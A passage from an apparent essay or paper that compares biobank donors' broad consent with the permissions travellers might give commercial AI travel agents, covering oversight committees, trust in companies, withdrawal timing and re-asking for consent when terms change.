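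An independent committee could still review an agent's general rules. It might decide, for example, whether a travel program may send passport numbers to several hotels to compare prices, or whether insurers may receive any calendar data. Volunteers in Dixon-Woods and colleagues' study wanted participants on such committees, and users could likewise sit on a committee for agents. The committee would never see individual bookings, so software would have to enforce its decisions.

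Biobank donors' trust may not carry over well to commercial agents either. Donors mostly volunteer to help other people, and many deal with universities and public health services, whereas travellers deal with companies that may earn a commission on what the agent buys. The Danish answers suggest that people are less willing to give general permission when a company will use their data. That EXCEED's participants were content is therefore poor evidence that users would be content to give a commercial agent broad permissions.

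The timing also differs. The few CHRIS participants who changed their minds took a median of 18 days to do so. By then the travel program would have bought the flight, and the trip might be over. The right to withdraw is therefore useful mainly for continuing access, such as a connection to a calendar or bank account.

Agents have some advantages over biobanks. Donors seldom see what researchers do with their samples, while travellers see a charge on their card and a ticket in their inbox, so they are more likely to notice a mistake. Asking again also takes an assistant much less effort than it takes a biobank that has to write to thousands of people. The assistant could follow the Generation Scotland volunteers' preference by not asking about routine uses and asking again when the terms change. If an insurance company bought the travel program, for instance, the traveller would probably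 want to know before the new owner's software opened their calendar.
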